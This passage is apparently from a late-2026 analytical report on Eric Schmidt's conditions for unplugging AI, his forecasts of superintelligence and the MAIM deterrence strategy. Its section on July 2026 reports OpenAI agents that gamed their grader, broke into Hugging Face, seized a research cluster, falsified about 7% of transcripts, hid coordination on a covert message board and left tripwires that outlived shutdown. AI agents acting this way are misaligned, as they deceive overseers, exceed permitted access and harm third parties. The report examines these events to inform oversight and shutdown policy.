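His answer to Bengio raises the same problem. He said that "stopping things in a globally competitive market doesn't really work", yet unplugging a system is a way of stopping it. He could reply that switching off one dangerous system is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up agents altogether. That is true of a minor experiment but much less true of a company's best model, which is the most likely to trigger the rule and the one its rivals would most like to see switched off.

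Schmidt expects AI to do much of the monitoring of other AI. Asked what he would do as emperor of the world for an hour, he said he would first make sure that the West won, then identify the worst possible cases and build a second AI system to watch the first. "Humans will not be able to police AI," he said. The second system might detect trouble, but a person or an institution would still have to decide how to respond, and the system could share the first one's flaws.

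### What is there to unplug?

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A company can load copies of them onto thousands of computers in several countries, so cutting the power to one building would stop only the copies there.

While a company keeps a model's weights to itself, it can switch the model off by refusing new requests and ending every running copy. The cloud companies that host the model could do the same. The main obstacle is that customers may have built the model into their hospitals, banks or call centres, where turning it off without warning could do serious harm. Whoever decides will therefore need time to become very sure that a shutdown is right.

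Nobody can unplug a model whose weights are free to download. In the Noema interview, Schmidt said that released models spread across the world immediately, including to Russia, Iran and North Korea. He wanted developers to build in safeguards that "evil people" couldn't remove. He also wanted to limit the spread of more powerful systems, which he called an unsolved problem. At TED, he said that the industry didn't yet consider open models a national or global danger, but that they might become one. By August 2026, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicted that open models would soon match the abilities of agents that had just broken into another company.

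Schmidt has described one arrangement in which literally unplugging an AI system would make sense. He told Noema that the United States and China would probably each end up with a few extremely powerful computers, housed on army bases and surrounded by barbed wire and machine guns. Each computer would have one site and one power supply. Today's leading models run in commercial data centres and serve the public, so his advice suits that future arrangement better than the present one.

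There is some evidence that companies can still shut down AI agents when they try. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but couldn't make them withstand a determined effort to shut them down. A company would still have to notice such an operation before it could stop it.

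### The agents of July 2026

The best test so far of Schmidt's advice is the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a difficult cybersecurity test, and each agent was supposed to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

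Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for ways to fool the program they believed would mark their work, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how it marked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI wasn't running the check they were trying to beat.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know about the board. Their staff rebuilt the software store, which incidentally wiped the board, and then restarted the tests. Agents created a new board on 8 July, the day OpenAI says it rebuilt the store.

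The agents attacked Hugging Face's systems from 11 July until the company cut them off on 13 July. Many of the agents stopped running at about the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Others turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers. Staff began to end the test runs only after OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, 11 days after the new board appeared.

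OpenAI then locked away the weights of the internal research model behind most of the attack. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It left its products running and says they worked normally throughout. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, had played a smaller part by copying some private test data from Hugging Face to a public page, yet the outside investigators were soon using that model to analyse the evidence.

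Quarantining the main model was relatively easy because it had no customers, but OpenAI reports that pausing training caused significant expense and delay. The pause is modest evidence against Schmidt's claim that stopping doesn't work in a competitive market, since a leading company did stop some of its most important work for a while. But it did so after an attack on another firm, not because it had crossed a limit set in advance.

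Ending individual agents also didn't always stop their work. Some had set up automatic tripwires that sent information to the board after they stopped running. Others passed their work to agents with more computing time left. Switching off an agent doesn't delete the notes and tools it has left for the next one, so a real shutdown has to cover those too.

### Have the triggers been met?

The July agents didn't clearly meet any of Schmidt's four conditions for unplugging an AI system. They weren't designing better AI, and nobody had given them weapons, unless skill at hacking counts as one. OpenAI doesn't report that any of them copied the model itself out of the company's systems.

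Schmidt's language trigger comes closest to being met. The agents wrote in clipped English full of abbreviations, which people could read but sometimes misread. Wijk and colleagues first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. More importantly, hardly anyone was reading the messages at the time. Schmidt wanted to unplug agents with a private language because people wouldn't know what they were doing, and OpenAI didn't know what these agents were doing even though they wrote in English.

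About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained falsified entries, where an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. The falsifications they found were small tests, aimed at the marking program and not at people. Still, the same trick could defeat a rule that depends on people watching what agents do.

The July incident most resembles Schmidt's story about the hospital, in which a system also broke into somebody else's computers to get something that would help with its task. Schmidt told the story to show why self-improvement is dangerous, but the July agents broke in without improving themselves. Breaking into other organisations' systems therefore belongs on the list as a separate item.

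Self-improvement may be the trigger that matters most now, because Schmidt appears to think it has begun. In an episode of the podcast Moonshots recorded no later than June 2026, he said it was "not happening yet" (The Singju Post, *Moonshots 241 w/ Eric Schmidt*). *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (Mark, 2026) reposts a clip that circulated on X on 29 November 2026, in which he says it is "occurring now, this month" and that he can't keep up with it. It is unclear where and when he said this. If the clip is recent, then by his own account the condition he named on ABC has been met and it is time to think seriously about unplugging, though he doesn't call for that in the words quoted from the clip.

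Others have drawn that conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also expects very rapid progress soon, called in November 2026 for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Schmidt may think self-improvement is under control for now, which would satisfy the version he gave at TED. But it's hard to see how people could be confident of controlling a process that moves too fast for them to follow.

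### Is a vague threshold good enough?

Schmidt was answering questions on stage and on television, not drafting a law, and there is a good argument for keeping such a rule loose, because nobody knows in advance what a dangerous system will do. If OpenAI had adopted an exact version of the language trigger in 2025, it would have agreed to switch off any agents that stopped using a human language. That rule would not have applied to the July agents, but a looser rule, to switch agents off when people can't tell what they are doing, would have applied from the start. Developers can also design around exact rules, which go out of date quickly in a field that changes every few months.

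A loose rule depends on somebody announcing that the line has been crossed, and that person usually works for the company that would lose by it. When change is gradual, each step looks much like the last, and someone can always argue for waiting another week. The staff who saw the message board in May had no rule that required anyone to act. Schmidt's own threshold seems to have moved as the technology got closer to it, even though he has no model to sell.

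Outside investigators can't easily fill the gap while companies set the terms. OpenAI decided which dates Wijk and colleagues could study and could remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report discloses any important removals. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that the law should require companies to accept an investigation after any incident above a preset level of severity.

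After the attack, OpenAI adopted a rule that requires a strict response but defines danger loosely. When its monitoring software raises one of the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. They don't need to prove first that the agents are dangerous. OpenAI wants software to eventually carry out the most urgent shutdowns without waiting for a person.

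OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That calculation is more useful than anything Schmidt has proposed about unplugging AI systems, but it also supports his idea of having a second AI system watch the first. OpenAI already had earlier versions of the software in July, and was using them on many of its training runs but not on these tests.

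## What is Schmidt's "San Francisco consensus", and how has it held up?

Schmidt has given dates for the self-improving AI that he thinks people may have to unplug. On 10 April 2025, the day before his TED interview, he told a biotechnology summit in Washington that AI would replace most programmers within a year and that superintelligence was six years away, as SAN's *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year* reported. He called this the San Francisco consensus because everyone who believed it was in San Francisco, and added that "it may be in the water", according to the transcript in *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*. This was apparently the first time he had used the name in public.

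### What did the forecast include?

Schmidt said that by April 2026, AI programmers would have replaced "the vast majority of programmers" and AI would be as good at maths as the best graduate students. He expected AGI between April 2028 and April 2030, and superintelligence by April 2031.

Schmidt used an unusually demanding definition of AGI: AI as smart as the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist, writer and politician. Most people use the term for AI that matches a capable human. He defined superintelligence as AI smarter than all humans put together. Seven months later, in a talk that Ray Data Co (2025) transcribed, he defined AGI simply as human-level intelligence. A system could meet the easier definition years before the harder one, so people may well disagree in 2030 about whether he was right.

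In his December 2025 essay *The San Francisco Consensus*, Schmidt traced the forecast to three beliefs that most leaders of AI development share. They think ever-larger models will keep producing rapid progress, superintelligence could be two to five years away, and AI will bring humanity unprecedented benefits. He added that they disagree about much else, including how likely AI is to destroy humanity. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Schmidt's remark that believers express all this in "hockey-stick graphs" of science, profits and human progress.

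### Why would progress speed up?

The argument starts from abilities that AI already has to some degree. A language model can follow instructions in ordinary words. With a memory, it becomes an agent that can carry out a task with many steps. Reasoning lets it plan those steps and try something else when one fails. Schmidt told the RAISE Summit in Paris on 9 July 2025 that reasoning can take thousands of times more electricity and queries (Sadki, 2025, *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*).

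An agent with all these abilities could do AI research, which is how recursive self-improvement would start. A laboratory would struggle to hire another thousand experts, but it could run as many copies of the agent as its computers could handle. In the March 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Schmidt described a belief in San Francisco that a million such agents would lead to superintelligence.

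However, a million AI researchers would not necessarily make progress a thousand times faster than a thousand researchers do. They would need computers for their experiments as well as for their own thinking, and would compete with each other for the same chips. Fortune (2025) reported Schmidt's view that electricity is AI's natural limit. In the March interview he put the coming power shortage for American data centres at 92 gigawatts. Ray Data Co (2026) notes his estimate that each gigawatt of capacity costs about $50 billion to equip, which brings the total to about $4.6 trillion. AI researchers might find ways to get more out of each chip, but the data centres would still need new power stations.

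### Does Schmidt believe it?

Schmidt believes that superintelligence is coming, but he usually expects it later than people who hold the San Francisco consensus. In Paris he said that the consensus was about three years and his own view about six, according to RAISE Summit's *AI and the Genesis of a New Epoch*. A week later, when asked about digital superintelligence, he answered "within 10 years", according to Moonshots Podcast's *moonshots ep183 eric schmidt superintelligence transcript* (2025), which is compatible with six years but commits him to much less.

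Schmidt's wording makes it easy to miss the difference between reporting the consensus and holding it. In April 2025 he introduced the predictions about programmers and mathematicians with "We believe, as an industry", which includes himself. By November he was talking about "a belief in our industry" and wondering whether the San Franciscans had got it from "the weather or the drugs". The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) nevertheless called the consensus his own theory, after a December talk in which he predicted that AI would learn by itself within four years. The mistake is understandable, because he had repeated the forecast for months and used it to warn governments that they were unprepared.

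The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. People who expect superintelligence soon are more likely to work on it, so a poll of AI laboratories will find many of them whether or not they are right. People at the laboratories also talk to each other constantly. But they see models that outsiders haven't used yet, and they may have noticed something real.

### The article against obsession

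On 19 August 2025 the New York Times published "Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.", by Schmidt and Selina Xu, who researches China and AI for his family office. They wrote that it was "uncertain how soon" AGI could be achieved. They also worried that the technology industry was so taken with this goal that it was alienating the public and missing crucial opportunities (quoted in New Savanna, 2025).

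Four months earlier, Schmidt had told the Washington audience that AI was "underhyped". He could hold both views, since a company can neglect useful products while it pursues AGI, even if AGI really is coming. But if AGI were three to five years away and as important as he said, laboratories would have good reason to concentrate on it. The article's advice makes most sense if there is a serious chance that the San Francisco consensus has the dates wrong.

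The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, read the article more cynically. It grouped Schmidt with Altman, who had started to say that AGI was never a good concept, and suggested that technology leaders were trying to get rid of a term they could no longer control. Schmidt's later writing doesn't fit this reading. In *HOW THE U.S. CAN LEAD*, an article for Time that December, Schmidt (2025) called the stakes of the race to AGI "immense" and wrote that it could shift the global balance of power.

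Schmidt and Xu wrote for the New York Times again in July 2026. This time they asked for AI to become a public project instead of belonging to a few corporations, according to Chief Organizer's *A Tech Turncoat on AI Boom* (2026). Their demand concerns who controls and benefits from AI, and it would make sense on either timetable.

### The predictions so far

| Prediction | Made | Due | Position in late 2026 |
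|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the vast majority of programmers | April 2025 | April 2026 | Wrong about jobs, though AI now does much more of the work |
| AI matches the best graduate students in maths | April 2025 | April 2026 | Right, and AI has since gone far beyond it |
| AI improves itself | March 2026 | March 2028 to March 2029 | Partly happening, depending on the definition |
| AGI | April 2025 | April 2028 to April 2030 | Not yet due |
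| Superintelligence | April 2025 | April 2031 | Not yet due |

The prediction about programmers failed as Schmidt worded it. In September 2026, five months after the deadline, Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that millions of software developers were using AI agents every day, so AI had not replaced most of them. In an October interview covered by Fore, Schmidt himself described the staff that companies no longer need as "glue people", who plan, coordinate and pass information around.

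But programmers' work has changed a lot. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026), Sholto Douglas, a technical leader at Anthropic, said that he had written code line by line 18 months earlier, and that a model could now work alone for a day or two like a junior colleague. Douglas works for a company that sells such models, but his description matches Gates's experience of Claude Code.

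Schmidt's maths prediction proved too cautious. In Paris in July 2025, he was already saying that Google's maths model performed as well as a 90th-percentile graduate student. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts that in the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI posted separate proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about the limits of computation, five hours apart.

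Schmidt predicted what AI would be able to do more accurately than how employers would use it. A laboratory can test a model's maths as soon as training ends, but a company that wants to replace its programmers has to trust the model, reorganise the work and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If adoption keeps lagging behind capability, AGI could arrive on Schmidt's schedule while most offices still employ people to do work it can do.

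### Has AGI moved further away?

In October 2026 Schmidt gave a cautious interview to Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Internetua's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, reports a forecast of AGI in five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036. Even 2031 is later than the latest date he gave in Washington. The account attributes the forecast to experts, so it may not be Schmidt's own, and he may have had a different definition of AGI in mind.

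He was cautious because he thought AI could not yet produce fundamental knowledge beyond its training data. A model given all the mathematics written up to 1902, he argued, would not discover general relativity. He thought the breakthrough would come when AI could recognise a pattern in one field and apply it in another, for example by using the laws of fluid flow to design a battery.

The Riemann proof a month later doesn't settle the question, because mathematicians had known for more than a century exactly what they wanted to prove, whereas Einstein had to work out that gravity needed a new theory and what kind. But Schmidt said in the same interview that AI had in the previous month solved ten maths problems long thought unsolvable, which suggests that it can do more than repeat what people have already found.

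He has been even less consistent about self-improvement. In Washington he said that computers were writing 10% to 20% of the code in OpenAI's and Anthropic's research programmes, and called this recursive self-improvement. At Harvard eight months later he said of AI learning on its own, "This is not true today." In March 2026 he said the consensus view was that it would happen in two to three years. In the undated clip that Mark reposted in November, Schmidt called the gains from it "so shocking" that he couldn't keep up. Some of the change in his account reflects real progress, but by the definition he used in Washington, self-improvement had begun before he gave that talk.

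### How much AI research can AI do?

OpenAI has published better evidence than any of these remarks. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Schmidt had told his Washington audience to expect intelligence that was "largely free", but the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower.

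Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast progress, but it doesn't double the speed of research, because people still have to do the rest of the work. If agents did 46% of the work instantly and perfectly and people did the remainder at their old speed, research would take 54% as long, making it about 1.9 times as fast. In practice, the speedup would be smaller, because people also have to check the agents' work, and experiments take time to run however quickly people design them.

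In September OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The trend makes that date look possible. If the ratio of successes to failures kept growing at the same pace, the agents would finish about nine in ten of the two-to-four-hour tasks by then. But a researcher also has to choose which questions deserve months of work and recognize when a project is failing, and success on tasks of a few hours is weak evidence of those abilities. Even if OpenAI hit its target for short tasks, it could still need people to run the laboratory.

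The figures therefore support the middle step of Schmidt's argument, that AI takes over more and more of the research. They give much less support to his conclusion that progress becomes too fast for people to follow.

### How far apart are the forecasters?

By late 2026 many people in the industry expected superintelligence sooner than Schmidt had predicted. On 17 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a speech at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He introduced the text, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), by writing that the world was in "the early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI starts to change things faster than people can follow. A month later, *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Silicon Valley's leaders thought that point had come. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, found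 experts who thought superintelligence could arrive in 2027.

Earlier in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was more sceptical, and would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. That is close to what Schmidt meant by AGI in Washington, and to the date he gave. The speed of progress in maths was a major reason for the change. This reasoning is sensible but not conclusive, because maths, like programming, is unusually easy for a computer to mark.

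Newport, a computer scientist and writer, rejects the whole forecast. He argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that larger language models won't be nearly enough, and that self-improvement is a story futurists have told since the 1960s to avoid the technical details. He is right that laboratories have not shown how self-improvement would lead all the way to superintelligence. But the age of the idea is no argument against it, and OpenAI's figures are the kind of detail he asks for. He also goes further than Schmidt and Xu did on the harm of fixating on superintelligence, blaming that fixation for the recklessness behind the Hugging Face break-in.

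AI researcher Ege Erdil takes rapid progress seriously but expects a longer wait for full automation. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, sums up his 27 November debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

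Erdil's and Kokotajlo's dates are 13 years apart, but they refer to different events, since AI could outthink every expert long before it takes over all human work. Their views were closer when Patel compared them on a single question. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought even the lower figure was high enough that the world needed a workable plan.

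## How is mutual assured AI malfunction supposed to work?

In March 2025, a month before he first spoke publicly of the San Francisco consensus, Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks and Wang (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). They argued that rival powers could keep each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They named this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

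Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. They and Schmidt wrote a short version of the paper for the public and a longer "expert version", which Hendrycks and colleagues revised on 14 April 2025. Schmidt has never said who should decide when to unplug a dangerous system. One possible answer in the paper is that a rival government might do it.

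### Why would rivals want to stop the project?

The case for sabotage starts from a dilemma:

1. Suppose one state is about to build superintelligence before anyone else.
2. It will either keep control of the system or lose control of it.
3. If it keeps control, it can use the system to dominate its rivals.
4. If it loses control, the system endangers every country, including those rivals.
5. The rivals are in danger either way, so they have reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

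Nuclear weapons help protect a country from domination by letting it threaten to retaliate. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that superintelligence could remove that protection, because it would speed up every kind of weapons research, including research that could make retaliation impossible. It might find a way to track submarines, locate mobile missile launchers or shoot down incoming missiles. The paper compares a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

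Hendrycks explained the danger of losing control in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast by the national security publication Lawfare. He imagined a laboratory that replaces about 200 human researchers with 100,000 AI researchers, each working 100 times as fast as a person. The paper calls this recursive self-improvement an "intelligence recursion". He said Bengio, Hinton and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever all thought people might lose control of it.

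Speed also explains why a small lead could frighten a rival. If AI made research ten times as fast, a country that started six months ahead would soon be five years ahead, measured at the old pace. Schmidt told a Washington audience in June 2025 that a country six months behind might see that it could never catch up and would have to consider bombing its opponent's data centres, according to Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*.

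The dilemma holds even if leaders disagree about AI safety. Those who think superintelligence is easy to control should fear domination by a rival, while those who think it is impossible to control should fear the system itself. The leading state might keep control and use its power with restraint, but its rivals couldn't rely on that.

They do need to believe that superintelligence is possible and fairly close. A government that agreed with Newport, who thinks nobody knows how to build it, would have no reason to risk a war over it. Hendrycks accepted this and expected the standoff to develop as more decision-makers adopted the views of what Schmidt called the "San Francisco school".

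The paper cites history to show that governments think this way. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war before it could build up a nuclear arsenal, and American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. No such attack took place, so these cases are better evidence that people consider preventive strikes than that they carry them out.

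### From spying to physical attack

A rival must first know that the project exists. Hendrycks thinks that would be easy, because satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert and people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared. He called the American AI industry "basically an open book" to China, because its staff use ordinary commercial software and many are Chinese nationals whose families Beijing could threaten. He stressed that he wasn't accusing them of spying.

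The paper then describes a ladder of responses, each more aggressive than the last:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what the project is doing and how close it is to success.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the work, so that the finished model is disappointing. The authors' precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
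3. **Overt cyberattacks.** The rival visibly disrupts a data centre or its power supply.
4. **Physical strikes.** The rival attacks the data centre itself.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A government would presumably try secret sabotage first, because it is less likely than an open attack to start a war. But the government may not know whether the sabotage has worked, while a destroyed building leaves less doubt. The authors think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, and Hendrycks told Frazier that they would be "pretty needless".

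The authors deny that they are calling for attacks, and they made this clearer when they revised the paper. The March summary said states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". The April version says they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The revision presents sabotage as a threat and narrows the targets from any competing project to those that could upset the balance of power.

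### Why might the threat be enough?

A government that expects its rivals to wreck a project has less reason to pay for it. Suppose it values sole possession of superintelligence at ten times what the project would cost. If it thinks rivals have a 95% chance of stopping the project, it can expect to get back only half of what it spends, so the project isn't worth funding. If it thinks the chance is 80%, it can expect to get back twice what it spends, so the threat of sabotage doesn't deter it.

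These numbers are only illustrative, but the more valuable superintelligence looks, the more reliable the sabotage has to be. Fear of starting a war or losing control of the system would also discourage the project.

Governments might try to protect their data centres instead. "Superintelligence Strategy" considers this impractical for the largest ones. Building underground would take several times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

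"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that once leaders understand all this, they will hold back without needing a treaty or having to trust each other's promises. The resulting stalemate would delay superintelligence and make it less likely that a state in a hurry loses control of its AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" between the AI superpowers. Hendrycks was more cautious on the podcast two weeks after publication, saying that he was describing where the world might be later and that he didn't think the idea had China's attention yet. Data centres were already vulnerable in 2025, but leaders won't be deterred until they know that a rival is prepared to exploit that vulnerability.

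### Keeping the standoff stable

The authors don't expect the standoff to look after itself. They propose several measures to stop it from turning into a war:

| Measure | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Tell rivals in advance which actions would bring which response | Stops a government from mistaking limited sabotage for the start of a war |
| Develop better ways to disable AI projects by cyberattack | Gives leaders an alternative to physical strikes |
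| Build large data centres far from cities | Keeps civilians out of danger if a strike does happen |
| Let rivals inspect data centres | Helps them tell an attempt at superintelligence from ordinary commercial AI |
| Use AI to carry out some inspections | Checks compliance without revealing company or military secrets |
| Agree not to fortify data centres | Preserves each side's ability to stop the other |
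| Keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes | Limits dangerous AI to governments that respond to threats |

The advice on location also applies to power plants. Hendrycks pointed out that attacking a data centre's power supply would do much more harm if the same plant also served a city. He borrowed the principle from nuclear planners, who at one stage decided to target military bases rather than cities.

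Inspections matter because the threat covers only some AI projects. A data centre that answers customers' questions may use the same chips as one that trains a superintelligence, and a rival that can't tell them apart might attack both. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that an AI inspector could read a project's code on site and report only whether it follows the agreed rules, though the paper acknowledges that this is speculative. Both governments would also have to trust the inspector, which could be difficult if either of them had built it.

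The agreement not to fortify is the strangest of these measures, because it would require governments to leave their most valuable computers exposed. The reasoning comes from missile defence. A country that can shoot down its enemy's missiles can attack without fearing retaliation, so even a defensive system looks threatening. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such systems in a 1972 treaty. Similarly, if one country buried its data centres, its rivals might conclude that it was about to race for superintelligence and decide to attack while they still could.

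Hendrycks applied the same logic to secrecy. He cited the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory, as an example of governments becoming safer by hiding less. But the United States left the missile treaty in 2002 and Open Skies in 2020, which suggests that such arrangements last only as long as both sides see a benefit.

Better defences against hackers could also undermine the plan. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 academic paper, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain as a deterrent, which would be dangerously unstable.

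"Superintelligence Strategy" does not say exactly what would justify sabotage, though this is essential to the plan. It lists defining the thresholds for escalation among the "wicked problems" of AI, which are open-ended and have no technical fix. As with Schmidt's conditions for unplugging AI, it is hard to say when self-improvement starts, but a mistake in deciding when to sabotage a rival's project could start a war.

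### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Under both MAIM and nuclear deterrence, each side can seriously damage the other and neither can reliably protect itself, so each avoids the move that would provoke an attack. Both forms of deterrence also depend on leaders who understand the danger and want to survive. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as an addition to nuclear deterrence, since the same countries would remain vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons.

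But Hendrycks told Frazier that he used the acronym largely to allude to the nuclear version, and that there were many differences. AI has enormous civilian uses, so governments will want to use it as well as restrict it. And nobody could repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. He also compared MAIM to the way China and the United States refrain from attacking each other's power grids. Either could probably do serious damage with a cyberattack, but each expects the other to respond in kind.

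Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish a country after it attacks, while MAIM threatens to stop a country before it finishes building an AI system. Nuclear punishment is so terrible that neither side should ever have to carry it out. A rival could act on MAIM's threat with a cyberattack that kills nobody, which makes the threat easier to believe but also more tempting to carry out.

A nuclear explosion is also unmistakable, whereas progress towards superintelligence is gradual and mostly hidden. The journalist Wright, in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, doubts the arrangement would be stable, partly because its rules are less clear than those of nuclear deterrence.

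### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Threatening data centres won't deter terrorist groups that don't have any. The second part of the strategy is therefore meant to deny such groups the means to misuse AI, much as governments restrict uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons. It covers chips, model weights and safeguards.

Tracking the most advanced AI chips is realistic because they come from very few factories and, according to Hendrycks, each costs at least $30,000. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments license exports, check that buyers still have their chips and confirm that old ones are out of use. Built-in software could also report the chips' locations, which would make smuggling harder.

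Weights are harder to control because anyone who gets hold of them can copy them. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls on developers to guard them against thieves and disloyal staff. It also warns that models whose weights are free to download increase the risk of terrorism.

Hendrycks doesn't want American companies to try to make themselves spy-proof against China. He thinks it would take many years and make them less competitive, since they would have to dismiss many of their best researchers. He also thinks it would make the standoff less stable, because China would know less about what the companies were doing. He therefore wants security good enough to keep out terrorists but not superpowers.

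Safeguards apply to models that companies run for their customers. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can check the identity of people who want help with sensitive biology. "Superintelligence Strategy" compares this to the way some companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for part of a known pathogen. Gates similarly calls for compulsory monitoring of models that can design molecules, though he would include free models as well.

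The authors expect Washington and Beijing to cooperate on this part, since a pandemic would threaten both. Frazier asked whether China might instead let a militant group have powerful AI to draw the United States into a war in the Middle East. Hendrycks thought this would be imprudent, because China couldn't easily hand over some of an AI system's dangerous abilities without others.

The plan for chips is sounder than the plan for weights. Training an advanced model takes a huge number of chips, which would be hard to smuggle, but running a finished model takes far fewer. If open models keep improving as quickly as OpenAI predicted after the Hugging Face attack, tracking chips will do less and less to stop misuse.

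### Competing without a race to superintelligence

The third part of the strategy is competitiveness, because the authors expect countries to keep competing even if they all avoid superintelligence. Hendrycks wants them to compete in areas such as robots, chips and drones, where a country can get ahead without threatening its rivals' survival.

Chips come first because the United States depends on Taiwan to make them. Hendrycks said that American and allied companies add more than 90% of the value in the AI chip supply chain, but that the chain ends in Taiwan. He cited forecasters who put the chance of a Chinese invasion this decade at 20% or more. An invasion or blockade could wipe out America's main advantage in AI, so "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends manufacturing advanced chips at home. It also recommends making it easier for AI scientists to immigrate.

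"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that the armed forces use drones with secure supplies of parts, and AI that helps commanders make decisions while people keep meaningful control over them.

They also propose legal duties for AI agents that follow the spirit of existing law. For example, clients can expect a human agent to take reasonable care and act in their interests, and an AI agent should have to meet a similar standard. Hendrycks told Frazier that companies shouldn't escape responsibility when a customer tells an agent to harass or hack someone. He accepted that this would raise costs, but thought the economy would need such rules in the long run.

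The last item is political stability. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that AI will spread false information and put people out of work, and says governments will need to deal with both to remain strong. Gates shares this worry but puts much more weight on the people who lose their jobs.

This part of the strategy could interfere with the plan for deterrence. Better chips help a country build drones and run its economy, but they also help it train a more powerful AI. A rival might not believe that a country was building a huge supply of these chips only for peaceful competition.

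### Which strategies do the authors reject?

Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a hands-off approach, in which companies face no required tests and can sell chips or release models to anyone. They think this would let terrorists and hostile governments obtain dangerous AI.

They also reject a voluntary pause. Armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and no government could be sure that the others had stopped. If MAIM succeeded, it would also pause work on superintelligence, but governments would stop because they feared sabotage, not because they had promised to.

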